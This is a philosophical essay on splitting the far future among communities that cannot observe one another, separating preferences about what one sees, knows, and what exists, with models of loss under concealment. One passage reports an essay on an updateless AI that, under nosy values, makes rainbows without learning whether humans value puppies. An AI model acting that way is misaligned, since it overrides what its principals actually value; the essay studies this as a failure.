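# Mutual Non-Observation and Preferences About What Exists

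## Dividing the future among communities that cannot see one another

Mutual non-observation is an arrangement in which no community can observe what happens in another's territory. The idea belongs to a family of proposals for a long-term future in which people or their successors settle other planets and galaxies but disagree about what to do with them. Under these proposals, each community receives a domain, meaning a region and its resources, and runs it by its own values. The agreement sets out what each community may do in its own domain, and its signatories normally know these terms. Some versions also put up barriers so that people in one domain never see how people in another live.

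People sometimes mind what others do even when it happens very far away and does them no harm. Dividing land among communities does not address this complaint. Barriers that keep the communities from seeing one another could, depending on what exactly people mind.

### Moral trade and the Milky Way

The case for dividing the future starts from doubt that everyone will come to share the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research institute Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that present moral agreement is a poor predictor of future agreement. Today, people of nearly every moral view want others to be healthy and rich, because health and wealth help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, the views diverge. A life designed for the most pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who thinks a good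 life consists in getting what one wants would find little to admire in it. The essay compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Its main hope is therefore trade. In a moral trade, parties with different values make an exchange that each thinks will make the world better. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter, Bob might start recycling on condition that Annie stops littering. Buying a caged bird to set it free is similar, with one party gaining money and the other achieving a moral aim.

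The gains could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose that most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of wellbeing in the universe. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill every other reachable galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. The majority gets a future close to the best it can imagine, because one galaxy is ample for what it wants. The utilitarians lose very little, since they give up only one galaxy out of a vast number.

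Two sets of values are resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. In the Milky Way case, dividing the resources achieves this. In other cases, the groups could combine what they value. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might build a single society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought's essay expresses doubt about trade between views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Two such views both want every galaxy, and neither can give anything up at little loss by its own standards. Similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both prize worship but serve different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

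The Milky Way split comes out nearly perfect for both groups only on the further condition that neither much minds what the other does with its share. The example of Annie and Bob assumes the opposite, since Annie bargains over Bob's conduct because she minds it. Suppose the common-sense majority finds the utilitarian galaxies horrifying, perhaps because nothing in them resembles a person. The majority still has the whole Milky Way, but by its own values the future may now be a bad one, and a larger or better Milky Way would not help.

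Caring about what others do can also expose a person to extortion. In an example from the same essay, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Giving Alice her own domain does not remove the threat, and might only give her a place to carry it out.

### The shells of *Stratified Utopia*

Nardo (2025) offers a fuller plan for dividing the cosmos in *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted to the discussion site LessWrong on 21 October 2025. Nardo places human values on a spectrum from mundane to exotic. Mundane values, such as raising children, the admiration of friends or a party at the weekend, can be satisfied with human-scale quantities, give more weight to the near future than the far one, and favour real atoms over simulation. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can always be satisfied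 further with more resources, give every century equal weight, and do not depend on what physical material a mind runs on. Nardo also divides resources into those near Earth in space and time and those far away. The near resources suit mundane values and the far ones suit exotic values, which Nardo calls a happy coincidence.

The resulting map is a set of shells around the Earth. At the centre is a world much like the present one, but without atrocities such as extreme poverty and factory farming, where people still drive to school and hold ordinary jobs. In successive shells further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies, and live inside computer simulations. The outer shells hold minds that are not human in any meaningful sense, then vast numbers of small beings in constant euphoria, and at the edge, matter arranged to serve some idealised value, with perhaps nobody there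 to experience it. Nardo considered dividing time instead, with the first million years for mundane values and the rest for exotic ones, but rejected this because people on Earth would eventually be told that their period had ended.

Nardo puts the chance of something like this at about 5%, based on four premises. The first, at 75%, is that resources go to the values to which they matter most. Nardo thinks many different processes would lead to this. In a market, people with mundane values would trade their claims on distant galaxies for guarantees about the Earth, and a small bargaining calculation in the essay gives the same split. Even an all-powerful ruler who held both kinds of value would use each region for whatever he most wanted from it. The second premise, at 50%, is that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the resources are divided. The third, at 45%, is that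 they still favour different things by then. Sacred sites support this premise, since a copy of Jerusalem in another galaxy would not satisfy a pilgrim. But people who compete for status might start to collect galaxies, and people with modest wants might tell their machines to make as much money as possible. The fourth premise, at 30%, is that the arrangement lasts.

The product of the four figures is 5.06%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive, and it is valid only if each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In the discussion under the essay, Nardo gave a range of 5 to 10% and accepted a reader's criticism that the argument had been built backwards from an attractive picture. The number is best treated as one writer's rough guess. The layout can be worth examining even if the guess is far too high, because Nardo also argues that the outcome would be desirable. Nardo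 estimates that mundane values do 99% as well with 1% of the cosmos as with all of it, and holds that no one would have anything to mourn.

The same reader challenged that last claim with a case that dividing territory cannot resolve. One person thinks the natural world is full of suffering, and another thinks living in an environment managed entirely by machines is a kind of torture. Each regards the other's utopia as worse than nothing, so if each gets a region, both see one utopia and one horror. Nardo answered that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold, and that people who see nature as a hell usually care about scale, so distant galaxies would matter much more to them than the Earth. Nardo also gave a more extreme example, a value that scores the world at minus one if any suffering exists on Earth and at zero otherwise, and admitted having no good answer to it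 except that it seems rare. The reader replied that people on both sides of the dispute about nature do exist, so somebody loses in any future.

That exchange matters more here than the percentages because the reader's objection concerns people who have preferences about a region they will never own or enter. Nardo's premises cover who wants which resources.

### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

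The political idea is older than the cosmic one. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be ideal for everyone. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), which summarizes his argument, recounts how he lists Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Picasso, the Buddha and some thirty others, adds the reader and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for each of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can start, join and leave communities as they choose. A minimal state protects everyone's rights and does little else. The framework is libertarian, but the communities within it need not be, and Nozick allowed that the framework might contain no capitalist institutions.

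He ruled out only those utopias that depend on force. A post on the blog A Thousand Nations, *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), describes the three kinds of utopian he distinguished. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into their way of life. Missionary utopians also want everyone to adopt it, but would only use persuasion. Existential utopians are content if their preferred community exists for those who want it, and they let others live differently. The framework can accommodate missionary and existential utopians, but missionaries need to be able to reach the people they hope to convert.

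Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, presents the idea as fiction and names Nozick as a forerunner. A wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and offers a ship to any band of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found islands of strict virtue, Objectivists found islands without business regulation, and some people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A limited central government forbids war between the islands, stops pollution from spreading between them, and guarantees that anyone may leave.

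It also lets each island decide how much information to accept from the others. If a community wants to live without modern technology, nobody may import televisions into it. Alexander supports this rule because people can be influenced by what they see. Tobacco advertisements neither injure nor rob anyone, yet more people smoke where the billboards are up, and he could not pass an open box of doughnuts without taking one. An island may therefore shut out whatever would change its people. Every child still learns from a government teacher that the other islands exist.

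By 2026 this idea had spread well beyond libertarians. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) judged Nozick's model to be arguably the closest thing to a consensus among researchers on progress, effective altruism and AI alignment about what a good distant future would look like. This is one author's reading of the literature, not based on a poll, but it helps explain why the details of such settlements now attract attention.

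### Division, non-interference and non-observation

These schemes combine up to three arrangements, and a settlement could adopt some without the others.

Division decides who controls which resources. It is meant to end competition for the same land and let each set of values have what it wants most, as in the Milky Way example. Non-interference forbids communities from invading, coercing or damaging one another. Without it, a division lasts only until someone grows strong enough to overturn it, which is why the Archipelago's government has an army. Nozick's framework includes both division and non-interference, and leaves people free to observe their neighbours.

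Non-observation stops information about one domain from reaching another. It is stricter than non-interference, because a traveller who only watches and reports back interferes with no one but still carries information between domains. Ramsahoye accordingly treats the openness of borders to people and ideas as a separate design choice from how firmly each community maintains its culture.

Non-observation can be one-way or mutual, meaning that neither side can see the other. *Stratified Utopia* includes one-way firewalls, which keep information about the outer shells from reaching the inner ones but let communities in the outer shells watch the Earth. In the Archipelago, each island sets its own level of contact with the rest and nobody may force more on it, so the barriers could differ from one island to the next.

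Nardo and Alexander use their barriers mainly to protect a way of life from outside influence, so that people can go on finding ordinary things meaningful or keep to their diets. Someone could also propose a barrier to answer people who think that what happens on the far side is wrong, but a barrier that protects a way of life may not answer them.

### Alder and Birch

Alder and Birch are two imaginary communities, each with its own domain. Alder forbids deadly combat, while Birch stages fights to the death between adults who have all freely chosen to take part. Neither community can enter the other's domain, and nothing that happens in Birch puts anyone in Alder at risk. Both have agreed to the division.

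The example leaves out the usual grounds for intervention, since Birch takes nothing that belongs to Alder and forces nobody into the arena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that on Nozick's view, a person who agrees to a boxing match waives the right not to be punched. Birch's citizens apply the same reasoning to killing. Many people in Alder will think it does not extend that far, but they signed terms that permit the fights.

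A community can sign a settlement because war, or sharing a territory with arenas in it, would be worse, and still wish the fights did not take place. Alder might try a moral trade like Annie and Bob's and offer Birch resources to give up the fights. If Birch accepts, fewer people die in arenas. If Birch wants more than Alder will give, the fights continue, and the remaining option is a barrier between the two domains.

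Suppose they build the barrier and it blocks observation in both directions. Birch may have complaints about Alder, for instance that a law against fighting treats adults like children, but the barrier bears on each community's complaints only through what it stops that community from seeing. For Alder, this means that no picture of a fight or report of a death will ever arrive from Birch. The fights will continue as before, and Alder's people will still know what the terms allow. Which of their objections does the barrier remove?

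## Preferences about what one sees, what one knows and what exists

The answer depends on what each person in Alder minds about the fights. Of three citizens, Ines objects only to seeing them, Jonas only to knowing about them, and Mara only to their taking place.

Ines has an experience preference, which is about what one perceives or feels. A convincing fake would upset her as much as a real fight, but a real fight that she never sees does not trouble her, even if she knows the date and place. Jonas has a knowledge preference, which is about what one believes or knows. One sentence in the settlement terms is enough to upset him, and so is a false report. If he wrongly came to believe that Birch had given up the fights, he would have everything he wants. Mara has a world-state preference, which is a preference that something be or not be the case, whether or not one ever learns of it. Whether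 she gets what she wants depends only on what happens in the arenas.

### A test that varies only the facts

If a pollster asked whether Birch should stop the fights, all three would probably say yes. For Ines and Jonas, ending the fights is one way to make sure that they never see or hear of one. The pollster could find out who minds the fights themselves by describing two cases that differ only in whether the arenas in Birch stand empty or people die in them every week. Everything the person will ever perceive and believe is the same in both cases. Someone who still prefers one of them has a world-state preference.

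The word "ever" matters because if news might leak out in ten years, Jonas would prefer the empty arenas as a precaution. Everything that happens inside Alder must also be the same in both cases. Otherwise a person who merely fears that Birch's fighters will one day invade would seem to care about the arenas themselves. Jonas may find the question unpleasant, since he has to think about the fights to answer it, but he is choosing between two lives in which he would believe the same thing about Birch.

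Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a harder example than Alder's. He imagines being an exile who wants his children's lives to go well but cannot communicate with them. An avalanche kills one of them, and he never hears of it. A parent in this position would prefer the case in which the child lives, although his own life and beliefs would be the same in both cases. His wish for the child to be well is therefore a world-state preference. His wish for a letter is different, because a forged letter with good news would comfort him just as much.

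A believer who wants no blasphemy anywhere also has a world-state preference, if she really means "anywhere". Some believers only want to avoid hearing blasphemy, and a wall would be enough for them. Others fear that God will punish Alder for what people say in Birch. The test removes that fear, because Alder fares the same in both cases. If the believer still prefers a Birch without blasphemy, she objects to the blasphemy itself. She may add that God hears it whatever barrier stands between the two communities.

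The most awkward case is someone who wants to know the truth about Birch, whatever it is. She wants her beliefs to match the facts, so if her beliefs stay fixed and the facts vary, she prefers the case in which she is right. By the test, she has a world-state preference, but what she wants to be true of Birch depends on what she believes. If she thinks there are fights, she would rather there were. Running the test once for each belief distinguishes her from Mara, who gives the same answer both times. The table shows all four people's preferences, assuming none of them ever sees a fight.

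| What stays fixed | What varies | Ines | Jonas | Mara | Someone who wants the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that there are no fights | The facts | No preference | No preference | Prefers no fights | Prefers no fights |
| Belief that there are fights | The facts | No preference | No preference | Prefers no fights | Prefers fights |
| There are no fights | The belief | No preference | Prefers to believe there are none | No preference | Prefers to believe there are none |
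| There are fights | The belief | No preference | Prefers to believe there are none | No preference | Prefers to believe there are some |

Jonas and the person who wants the truth both have preferences about what they believe or know. Jonas hopes that a barrier will keep the fights out of his mind, whereas a barrier frustrates her preference if it leaves her ignorant or mistaken. Parfit describes a similar wish, that other people not deceive him. Merely believing that everyone is honest with him would not fulfil this wish.

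### Felt satisfaction and fulfilment

The examples separate two meanings of the word "satisfied". Felt satisfaction is the feeling that one has what one wants, while fulfilment is the desired state of affairs occurring. Heathwood gives the standard definition of fulfilment in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), a survey of the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants. On this definition, the desired state of affairs only has to occur, and the person need not know of it or feel anything.

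A preference can be fulfilled without the person feeling satisfied, and the reverse is also possible. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers, but Parfit never finds out and so feels nothing. If Birch falsely announced that it had closed its arenas, Mara would celebrate even though the fights were still going on. Jonas gets what he wants by not knowing about the fights, but he can hardly enjoy it, because to be glad of his ignorance he would have to remember that the fights exist.

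Philosophers disagree about whether people benefit when their preferences are fulfilled without their feeling it. Parfit finds it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes his own life go better. Heathwood considers whether Parfit's ignorance is the problem, and finds a benefit more plausible in a version where he learns of the recovery. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, does not think learning of it makes the difference. To Barrett, even a person who hopes for the stranger's recovery for years and hears of it at once does not seem better off simply because the wish came true. The three definitions do not depend on the answer, because Mara can want the fights to stop without expecting to gain by it, just as Parfit wants the stranger to live.

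### Nosiness, altruism and complicity

Ines, Jonas and Mara all have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do within those people's own domain. A preference about such conduct is nosy whether the person minds seeing it, knowing about it or its happening at all. Nosy preferences are closely related to what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences and the social choice theorist Julian Blau called meddlesome ones. A world-state preference need not be nosy. For example, Mara may also want an old forest in Alder to outlive her, which has nothing to do with what anyone does in Birch.

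World-state preferences are also easy to confuse with altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* sets out the standard account, on which altruism requires an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, meaning a desire for it that is not a means to something else. Such a desire is a world-state preference, since how well another person's life goes does not depend on what the altruist believes. But many world-state preferences have nothing to do with anyone's well-being. The entry's examples include wanting great works of art to survive and space exploration to continue. It also cites Bishop Joseph Butler's 1726 observation that revenge makes people want others to come to harm.

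Mara could be an altruist who pities the fighters. Or she could accept that they live exactly as they wish and still think the fights are wrong. Moral objections of this kind are not altruistic, because altruism covers only what people do out of concern for the good of others, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Barrett's notation for desire can express this difference. Philosophers commonly treat a desire as a three-part relation in which an agent A wants a proposition x to be true with strength s. Barrett adds a target t, the person for whose sake A wants it, and writes the relation as D(A, x, s, t). One might want a friend's child to be safe for the child's sake, for the friend's sake, or for no one's in particular. The first three terms cannot capture this, because a father who wants his daughter to win an award for her sake may want it just as strongly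 as one who wants it for his own.

A critic could reply that the two fathers want the award only as a means, one to his daughter's happiness and the other to basking in her success. Barrett answers that the difference remains when a person wants something for its own sake, as people usually want a friend's child to be safe.

The target of Mara's objection affects what would meet it. Suppose Birch learns to revive its dead fighters the next morning, in perfect health. Much of her objection may disappear if she objected for the fighters' sake, but it may hardly change if she objected to killing as entertainment, for no one's sake in particular.

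A preference can also be about one's own role. Another citizen of Alder might accept the fights as long as she is not complicit in them. Even if nobody in Alder knew that its steel ended up in Birch's swords, she would prefer that it did not, so hers is also a world-state preference. Hiding the trade from her would not fulfil it, but ending the trade would, even if the fights continued. If neither she nor Mara contributed to the fights, only Mara would still prefer the arenas empty.

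In practice, she may find it hard to avoid being involved in the fights. She signed terms that permit them, and if she helped pay for the barrier, she also helped hide them.

Parfit's exile wants his children's lives to go well, and he also wants to have been a successful parent, which is a preference about his own life. When an avalanche kills one of his children, his first wish is defeated, but he has not failed as a parent. In another version of the story, one child cannot find work because of the education the exile gave him. Here the exile has failed as a parent, although he will never find out. Parfit uses the two cases to explain what he calls the Success Theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that it fulfils his preferences about his own life. On this theory, the exile's failure as a parent is bad for him, but his child's death in the avalanche is not.

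Some desires to help are hard to classify because they refer to the person who has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich and colleagues hold that the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering is neither clearly altruistic nor clearly self-interested. Someone with this desire would be a little disappointed if a doctor relieved the suffering first.

### Wanting good things to exist

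World-state preferences can also be hopes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. The essay calls these moral public goods because once one exists, everyone who wanted it has it, no matter who paid. People benefit personally from ordinary public goods like clean air or street lighting, but they care that a moral public good exists even if they get nothing out of it personally.

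Forethought credits the economist Milton Friedman with the first account of the idea, in 1962. But Friedman's wording fits a preference about what one sees. He wrote, "I am distressed by the sight of poverty", and added that he benefits from its relief whoever pays for it. Someone distressed only by the sight would benefit equally if the poor moved out of view. Forethought's definition excludes this kind of preference because it requires that people want the poverty itself to end.

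The essay's main example is a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself or with something that everyone values, perhaps civilizations of happy people. Suppose that a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person and a galaxy of his own simulations is worth 1,000, while other people's simulations are worth almost nothing to him. If everyone makes simulations, each person gets 1,000. If everyone makes the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. On these assumptions, an agreement to make the shared good benefits each participant whenever the number of participants exceeds the ratio of the two values, which here is 1,000. But each person would get even more, 1,000,999, if he alone made simulations while everyone else made the shared good, so the agreement needs some means of enforcement.

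Nobody in the example has to visit the galaxies. The shared good brings fulfilment to all the owners alike. Some may also feel a warm glow from having contributed, which Forethought counts as a private good because only contributors feel it. A person can also want the simulations to exist without ever seeing them, so a world-state preference can be entirely self-centred.

The example assumes that people have preferences of this kind, and that the value of satisfying them rises in proportion to the resources spent. Forethought is unsure about both. If people's values have nothing in common, there is no shared good to agree on. A large group might also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

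### Caring about other possible worlds

*Geometric UDT* (2025), an essay posted to LessWrong, discusses preferences about worlds that, unlike the galaxies in Forethought's example, do not exist. It considers an AI that must learn what humans value and that follows updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT picks the policy that looks best in advance and never revises its probabilities based on evidence, although the policy may prescribe different actions in different circumstances.

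Suppose the AI initially thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The best policy is to find out which they value and make that. Its expected value is 95 (half of 100 plus half of 90).

Now suppose the values are nosy, meaning that if humans in fact value rainbows, they also want rainbows in the possible world where humans value puppies, and likewise for puppies. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they do not, for an expected value of 100. Finding out what humans value and making it is still worth only 95, because under either hypothesis only one world contains the right thing. The AI therefore makes rainbows without checking, even if humans value puppies.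 The essay treats this as a failure and proposes a bargain between the two hypotheses, so that neither loses everything.

The essay allows for preferences about what exists because human values may well include them, although ruling them out would be simpler. Its example is the Game of Life, a mathematical grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Someone who cares about the patterns in it, including those no computer has ever displayed, already cares about something beyond her own surroundings.

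One reader argued that if neither hypothesis about human values includes a preference about which world is real, rainbows are the right choice because they take fewer resources to make. The reply was that this would hold if humans liked rainbows and puppies equally, but if the even odds express doubt about which one humans value, rainbows may be a catastrophe for them. Another reader objected to calling values without this nosiness "nice neighbors", since such neighbors would not care if everyone around them were being tortured.

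A merely possible world is the extreme case of concealment, since nobody could observe it even without a barrier. Mara can object to the actual deaths in Birch without caring about fights that might have happened but never did. She might have a more modest wish of that kind, that Alder never hold fights even if its people came to love them. That wish also applies to a future in which she no longer shares it.

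### Mixed objections

Ines, Jonas and Mara are simplified cases, and most real objections mix several motives. Forethought makes the same point about moral public goods. A person may want to prevent human extinction partly because she does not want to die and partly because she wants people to exist in the future. An ordinary citizen of Alder might feel sick at footage of a fight, dislike any reminder of the terms, pity the fighters and worry about Alder's steel.

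These reactions also depend on one another. Many people who enjoy a duel on stage could not watch a real killing that looked exactly the same, so they are upset by the sight combined with the belief that it is real. People who cannot bear to know of some cruelty usually feel that way because they wish it were not happening, so their distress is good evidence of a world-state preference. Hiding the cruelty from them may relieve the distress, but it does not give them what they wished for.

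When someone has mixed motives, a choice between two cases in which people are mistaken can show which motive is stronger. In the first case, the fights stop, but everyone in Alder still believes they are happening. In the second, the fights continue, but everyone in Alder believes they have stopped. Mara picks the first case, Jonas picks the second for the comforting belief, and Ines does not mind, since she sees nothing either way. A person with mixed motives has to weigh her peace of mind against the deaths, and her answer may well depend on how many there are. She might accept the comforting belief at one death a year but refuse it at ten thousand.

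## What concealment changes and what it leaves unchanged

The barrier between Alder and Birch gives Ines everything she wants, because she will never see a fight. It does nothing for Mara. Whether she gets what she wants depends on what happens in the arenas, not on what she perceives or believes about them, and concealment changes only perceptions and beliefs.

The first premise follows from the definition of concealment, which is keeping a fact or a sight from someone without changing the fact. A real barrier might also change the number of fights. It could reduce them if Birch's fighters hope for fame abroad, or increase them if foreign disapproval has been holding the numbers down. Mara would care about either change, but only because the number of deaths had changed.

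The second premise needs a limit, because some world-state preferences are about other people's minds. A father in Alder might want his children never to see a fight, whether or not he would find out. The barrier satisfies this preference. The argument therefore covers only world-state preferences about the practice itself, like Mara's, and not preferences about who sees it.

After fifty years without news from Birch, Mara might also stop caring what goes on there. The barrier would then have removed her preference without fulfilling it, much as a man who gives up hope of becoming a pianist still cannot play.

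### Why contentment is not enough

Feeling satisfied is different from having a preference fulfilled, so a defender of the barrier who accepts all this cannot dismiss Mara's complaint just because she will be content. The philosopher W. D. Ross drew this distinction in 1939, and Feinberg applies it in *Harm and Self-Interest* to a case much like Mara's. A man spends thirty years building up an institution, for the good it will do and for his own glory. A month before he dies, it collapses and he is disgraced. His friends hide the news from him, and he dies contented.

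Feinberg thinks it would not be very controversial to say that the man's interests suffered grievous harm. A weaker claim is enough here: the man wanted his institution to survive, and it did not. His friends could protect his mood by lying well, but the institution was still in ruins.

The defender might answer that the man was happy, and that happiness is what counts. Wayne Davis's theory of happiness, which Feldman (2007) examines in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, supports the first claim. It holds that to be happy at a given time is to believe that the things one wants to be true are true. On this view, if Mara believes Birch's lie that it closed the arenas, she is as happy as she would be if it had closed them.

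Even if Davis is right about happiness, Mara's happiness depends on her caring about something other than happiness. Feinberg points out that people feel satisfied because they think they have got what they wanted. If they wanted those things only for the pleasant feelings, the feelings would never come. Mara is glad to hear that the arenas have closed because she thinks people have stopped dying in them. If she cared only about feeling glad, the announcement would not make her glad.

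Feinberg wrote that most people think the important thing is to get what they want, even if it brings them no joy. Parfit objected that this is less clear when a person expects to be disappointed by getting it. Feinberg then limited the claim to cases in which the person will never find out, and said that everyone would agree about those. Mara's case, behind the barrier, is one of them.

"Everyone" is probably too strong. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, for example, defends the view that a person benefits only when she both desires something and is aware of it. But this view doesn't support the reply either. Nobody can be aware that the fights have ended while they are still going on, so if Mara is deceived, she has a false belief and doesn't benefit.

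The reply also requires Mara to believe that the arenas are empty. A barrier only stops her from seeing them, and she knows the terms, so the barrier alone will not make her content.

### A simple model of loss

A formula can keep these effects apart. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from the literature:

Loss = *s* (if she sees the fights) + *k* × credence + *w* (if the fights take place)

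A citizen's credence is how probable she thinks it is that the fights take place, from 0 (certain they do not) to 1 (certain they do). The number *s* measures how much she minds seeing the fights, *k* how much she minds knowing about them, and *w* how much she minds that they happen. Ines has an *s* of 10, Jonas a *k* of 10, and Mara a *w* of 10, and their other values are 0. Petra, a fourth citizen, has an *s* of 3, a *k* of 2 and a *w* of 5.

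| Situation | Ines | Jonas | Mara | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights continue, open view | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fights continue behind a barrier, terms known | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Fights continue behind a barrier, Alder believes a false assurance that they have ended | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fights have ended, Alder wrongly believes they continue | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The four are equally unhappy with Birch until something is hidden, and then they differ. Mara's loss falls only when the fights end. Petra's loss falls with each step, but half of her original loss remains after Alder has hidden all it can. All four losses reach zero only if the fights end and Alder knows they have.

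The formula adds up three reactions as if they were independent, though a person who minds the fights more will usually mind knowing about them more too. It also simplifies by treating *w* as all or nothing. Making *w* grow with the number of deaths would not strengthen the case for the barrier, because the barrier does not change that number.

But a barrier can affect whether Alder ever pays Birch to stop. Suppose each citizen's loss is measured by the days of work they would give to be rid of it. With an open view, the four would together give up to 40 days to end the fights. Behind the barrier, Ines would give nothing and Petra only 7, so the total falls to 27. If Birch's price is 30 days, Alder can raise enough to end the fights before it builds the barrier but not afterwards, even if nobody leaves the paying to others. With the false assurance, nobody would offer anything, since they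 would all think the fights had already stopped. Mara therefore has a reason to vote against the barrier even though it takes nothing from her directly, because it would satisfy some of the people whose help she needs.

### The barrier and the terms

Jonas loses in the second row, even though he objects only to knowing about the fights, because he signed the settlement and already knows what it was for. The barrier stops new reports, which may spare him reminders, but it does not remove what he knew when he signed. A barrier by itself helps Ines, and it helps Petra to the extent that her preferences resemble Ines's.

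To help Jonas, a settlement would have to hide the fact itself and any terms that reveal it. The Archipelago does not do this, since every child there learns that the other islands exist. Nardo goes further in *Stratified Utopia*, where people in the inner shells do not know about the outer ones. Someone with Jonas's preference who grew up in an inner shell would have a loss of zero.

That works for people born after the agreement. But the negotiators knew what the outer shells were for. They could lose that knowledge only by forgetting it or coming to believe something false, and each policy has its own problems.

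A settlement could also use vague terms. It might say only that each community makes its own laws, and never mention arenas. Jonas would then know that Birch is allowed to hold fights, but not whether it does. His credence that it does would be between 0 and 1, and a barrier would keep it there.

### When people are unsure

Suppose Jonas's credence that Birch holds fights is 0.5, and his loss is 5. Alder can either seal the border or let in a written report that settles the question. If the report comes, Jonas's credence will go to either 1 or 0. He considers the two equally likely, so his expected credence is still 0.5.

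The same is true of any starting credence and any piece of evidence, however weak. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the rule with witch trials, as described by Spee, a confessor to many of the accused. If an accused woman fled, her accusers said this proved her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Probability theory does not allow both outcomes to count as evidence of guilt. If one should raise a person's credence, the other should lower it. If Jonas thinks the report would make him more convinced of the fights whatever it contained, he should be more convinced already, so he cannot use this as a reason to avoid the report.

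He may still be right that bad news is likely. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses about a repeated trial. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half; under the second, it could be anything from 0 to 1. She starts with equal confidence in each, and after five successes in a row her credence in the second has risen to 0.84. She now expects a sixth success with probability 0.80, which would raise that credence to 0.90, and a failure with probability 0.20, which would lower it to 0.60. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out, so her expected credence is still 0.84.

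If Jonas's distress is proportional to his credence, as the formula assumes, the barrier makes no difference to him on average. He expects a loss of 5 with or without it. The barrier can reduce that loss only if his distress grows disproportionately as he becomes more certain.

Some people hardly notice a faint suspicion and suffer mainly when they are sure. Their distress might grow with the square of their credence. At a credence of 0.5, they would then feel 0.25 of the distress that certainty would bring. Looking would bring full distress half the time, for an average of 0.5, so the barrier helps them. Other people find a nagging doubt almost as bad as knowing. If their distress grows with the square root of their credence, the barrier leaves them with a distress of 0.71, and they would do better to look.

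Many people may fit neither description. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) give the example of a patient who prefers accurate medical tests when fairly sure they are healthy and avoids them when fairly sure they are ill. *Information Greenhouse (2024)*, a paper about people who avoid medical tests, begins with a model in which people always prefer to find out later. It then notes that real attitudes are more complicated and considers a curve that bends one way for pessimists and the other way for optimists.

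Distress could follow a similar curve in Alder, rising steeply at the first suspicion, leveling off during serious doubt, and rising steeply again as the person approaches certainty. One such curve is 4(*c* − 0.5)³ + 0.5, where *c* is credence. The table compares it with the simpler cases, setting the distress of certainty at 1.

| How distress grows | Starting credence | Average distress with barrier | Average distress after looking |
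|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to credence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the square of credence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| With the square root of credence | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Steeply at both ends | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Steeply at both ends | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The last two rows could describe the same person at different times. The barrier deprives her of probable good news when she doubts that the fights happen, but protects her when she thinks they probably happen. A single rule for the border would therefore help some people who dislike knowing and hurt others, even if they all had the same temperament.

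Attention complicates this further. Golman et al., in *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, acknowledge that a strictly Bayesian reasoner, who updates by the rules of probability, might find it strange to expect news to change how she feels on average. But they assume that news makes people attend more to what they now believe, so knowing something affects them most when they first find out. If bad news made Jonas dwell on the fights twice as much, his loss would be 20 instead of 10. Good news would still leave him at zero, so his average loss from looking would be 10, against 5 behind the barrier. The barrier's advantage would shrink as the news grew old. It would also be smaller if good news gave him a pleasure of its own, since he would dwell on that too.

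These figures all assume that the barrier itself reveals nothing about what is behind it. Suppose Birch would ask for one with probability 0.8 if it held fights and 0.2 if it did not. Someone in Alder whose credence that Birch holds fights started at 0.5 should move to 0.8 on hearing of the request. If distress grows with the square of credence, hers rises from 0.25 to 0.64 before the barrier is built. A settlement could avoid this by sealing every border by default, so that no community has to ask. She would still lose some evidence, because a long silence from Birch across an open border is evidence that nothing terrible is happening there, whereas with a barrier she would hear nothing either way.

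None of this affects Mara's *w*. If there is an even chance that Birch holds fights, her expected loss is 5, whether or not she looks and no matter how her feelings respond to doubt. Looking might help her, because she could then decide whether to offer Birch a trade.

### The effect on a bargain

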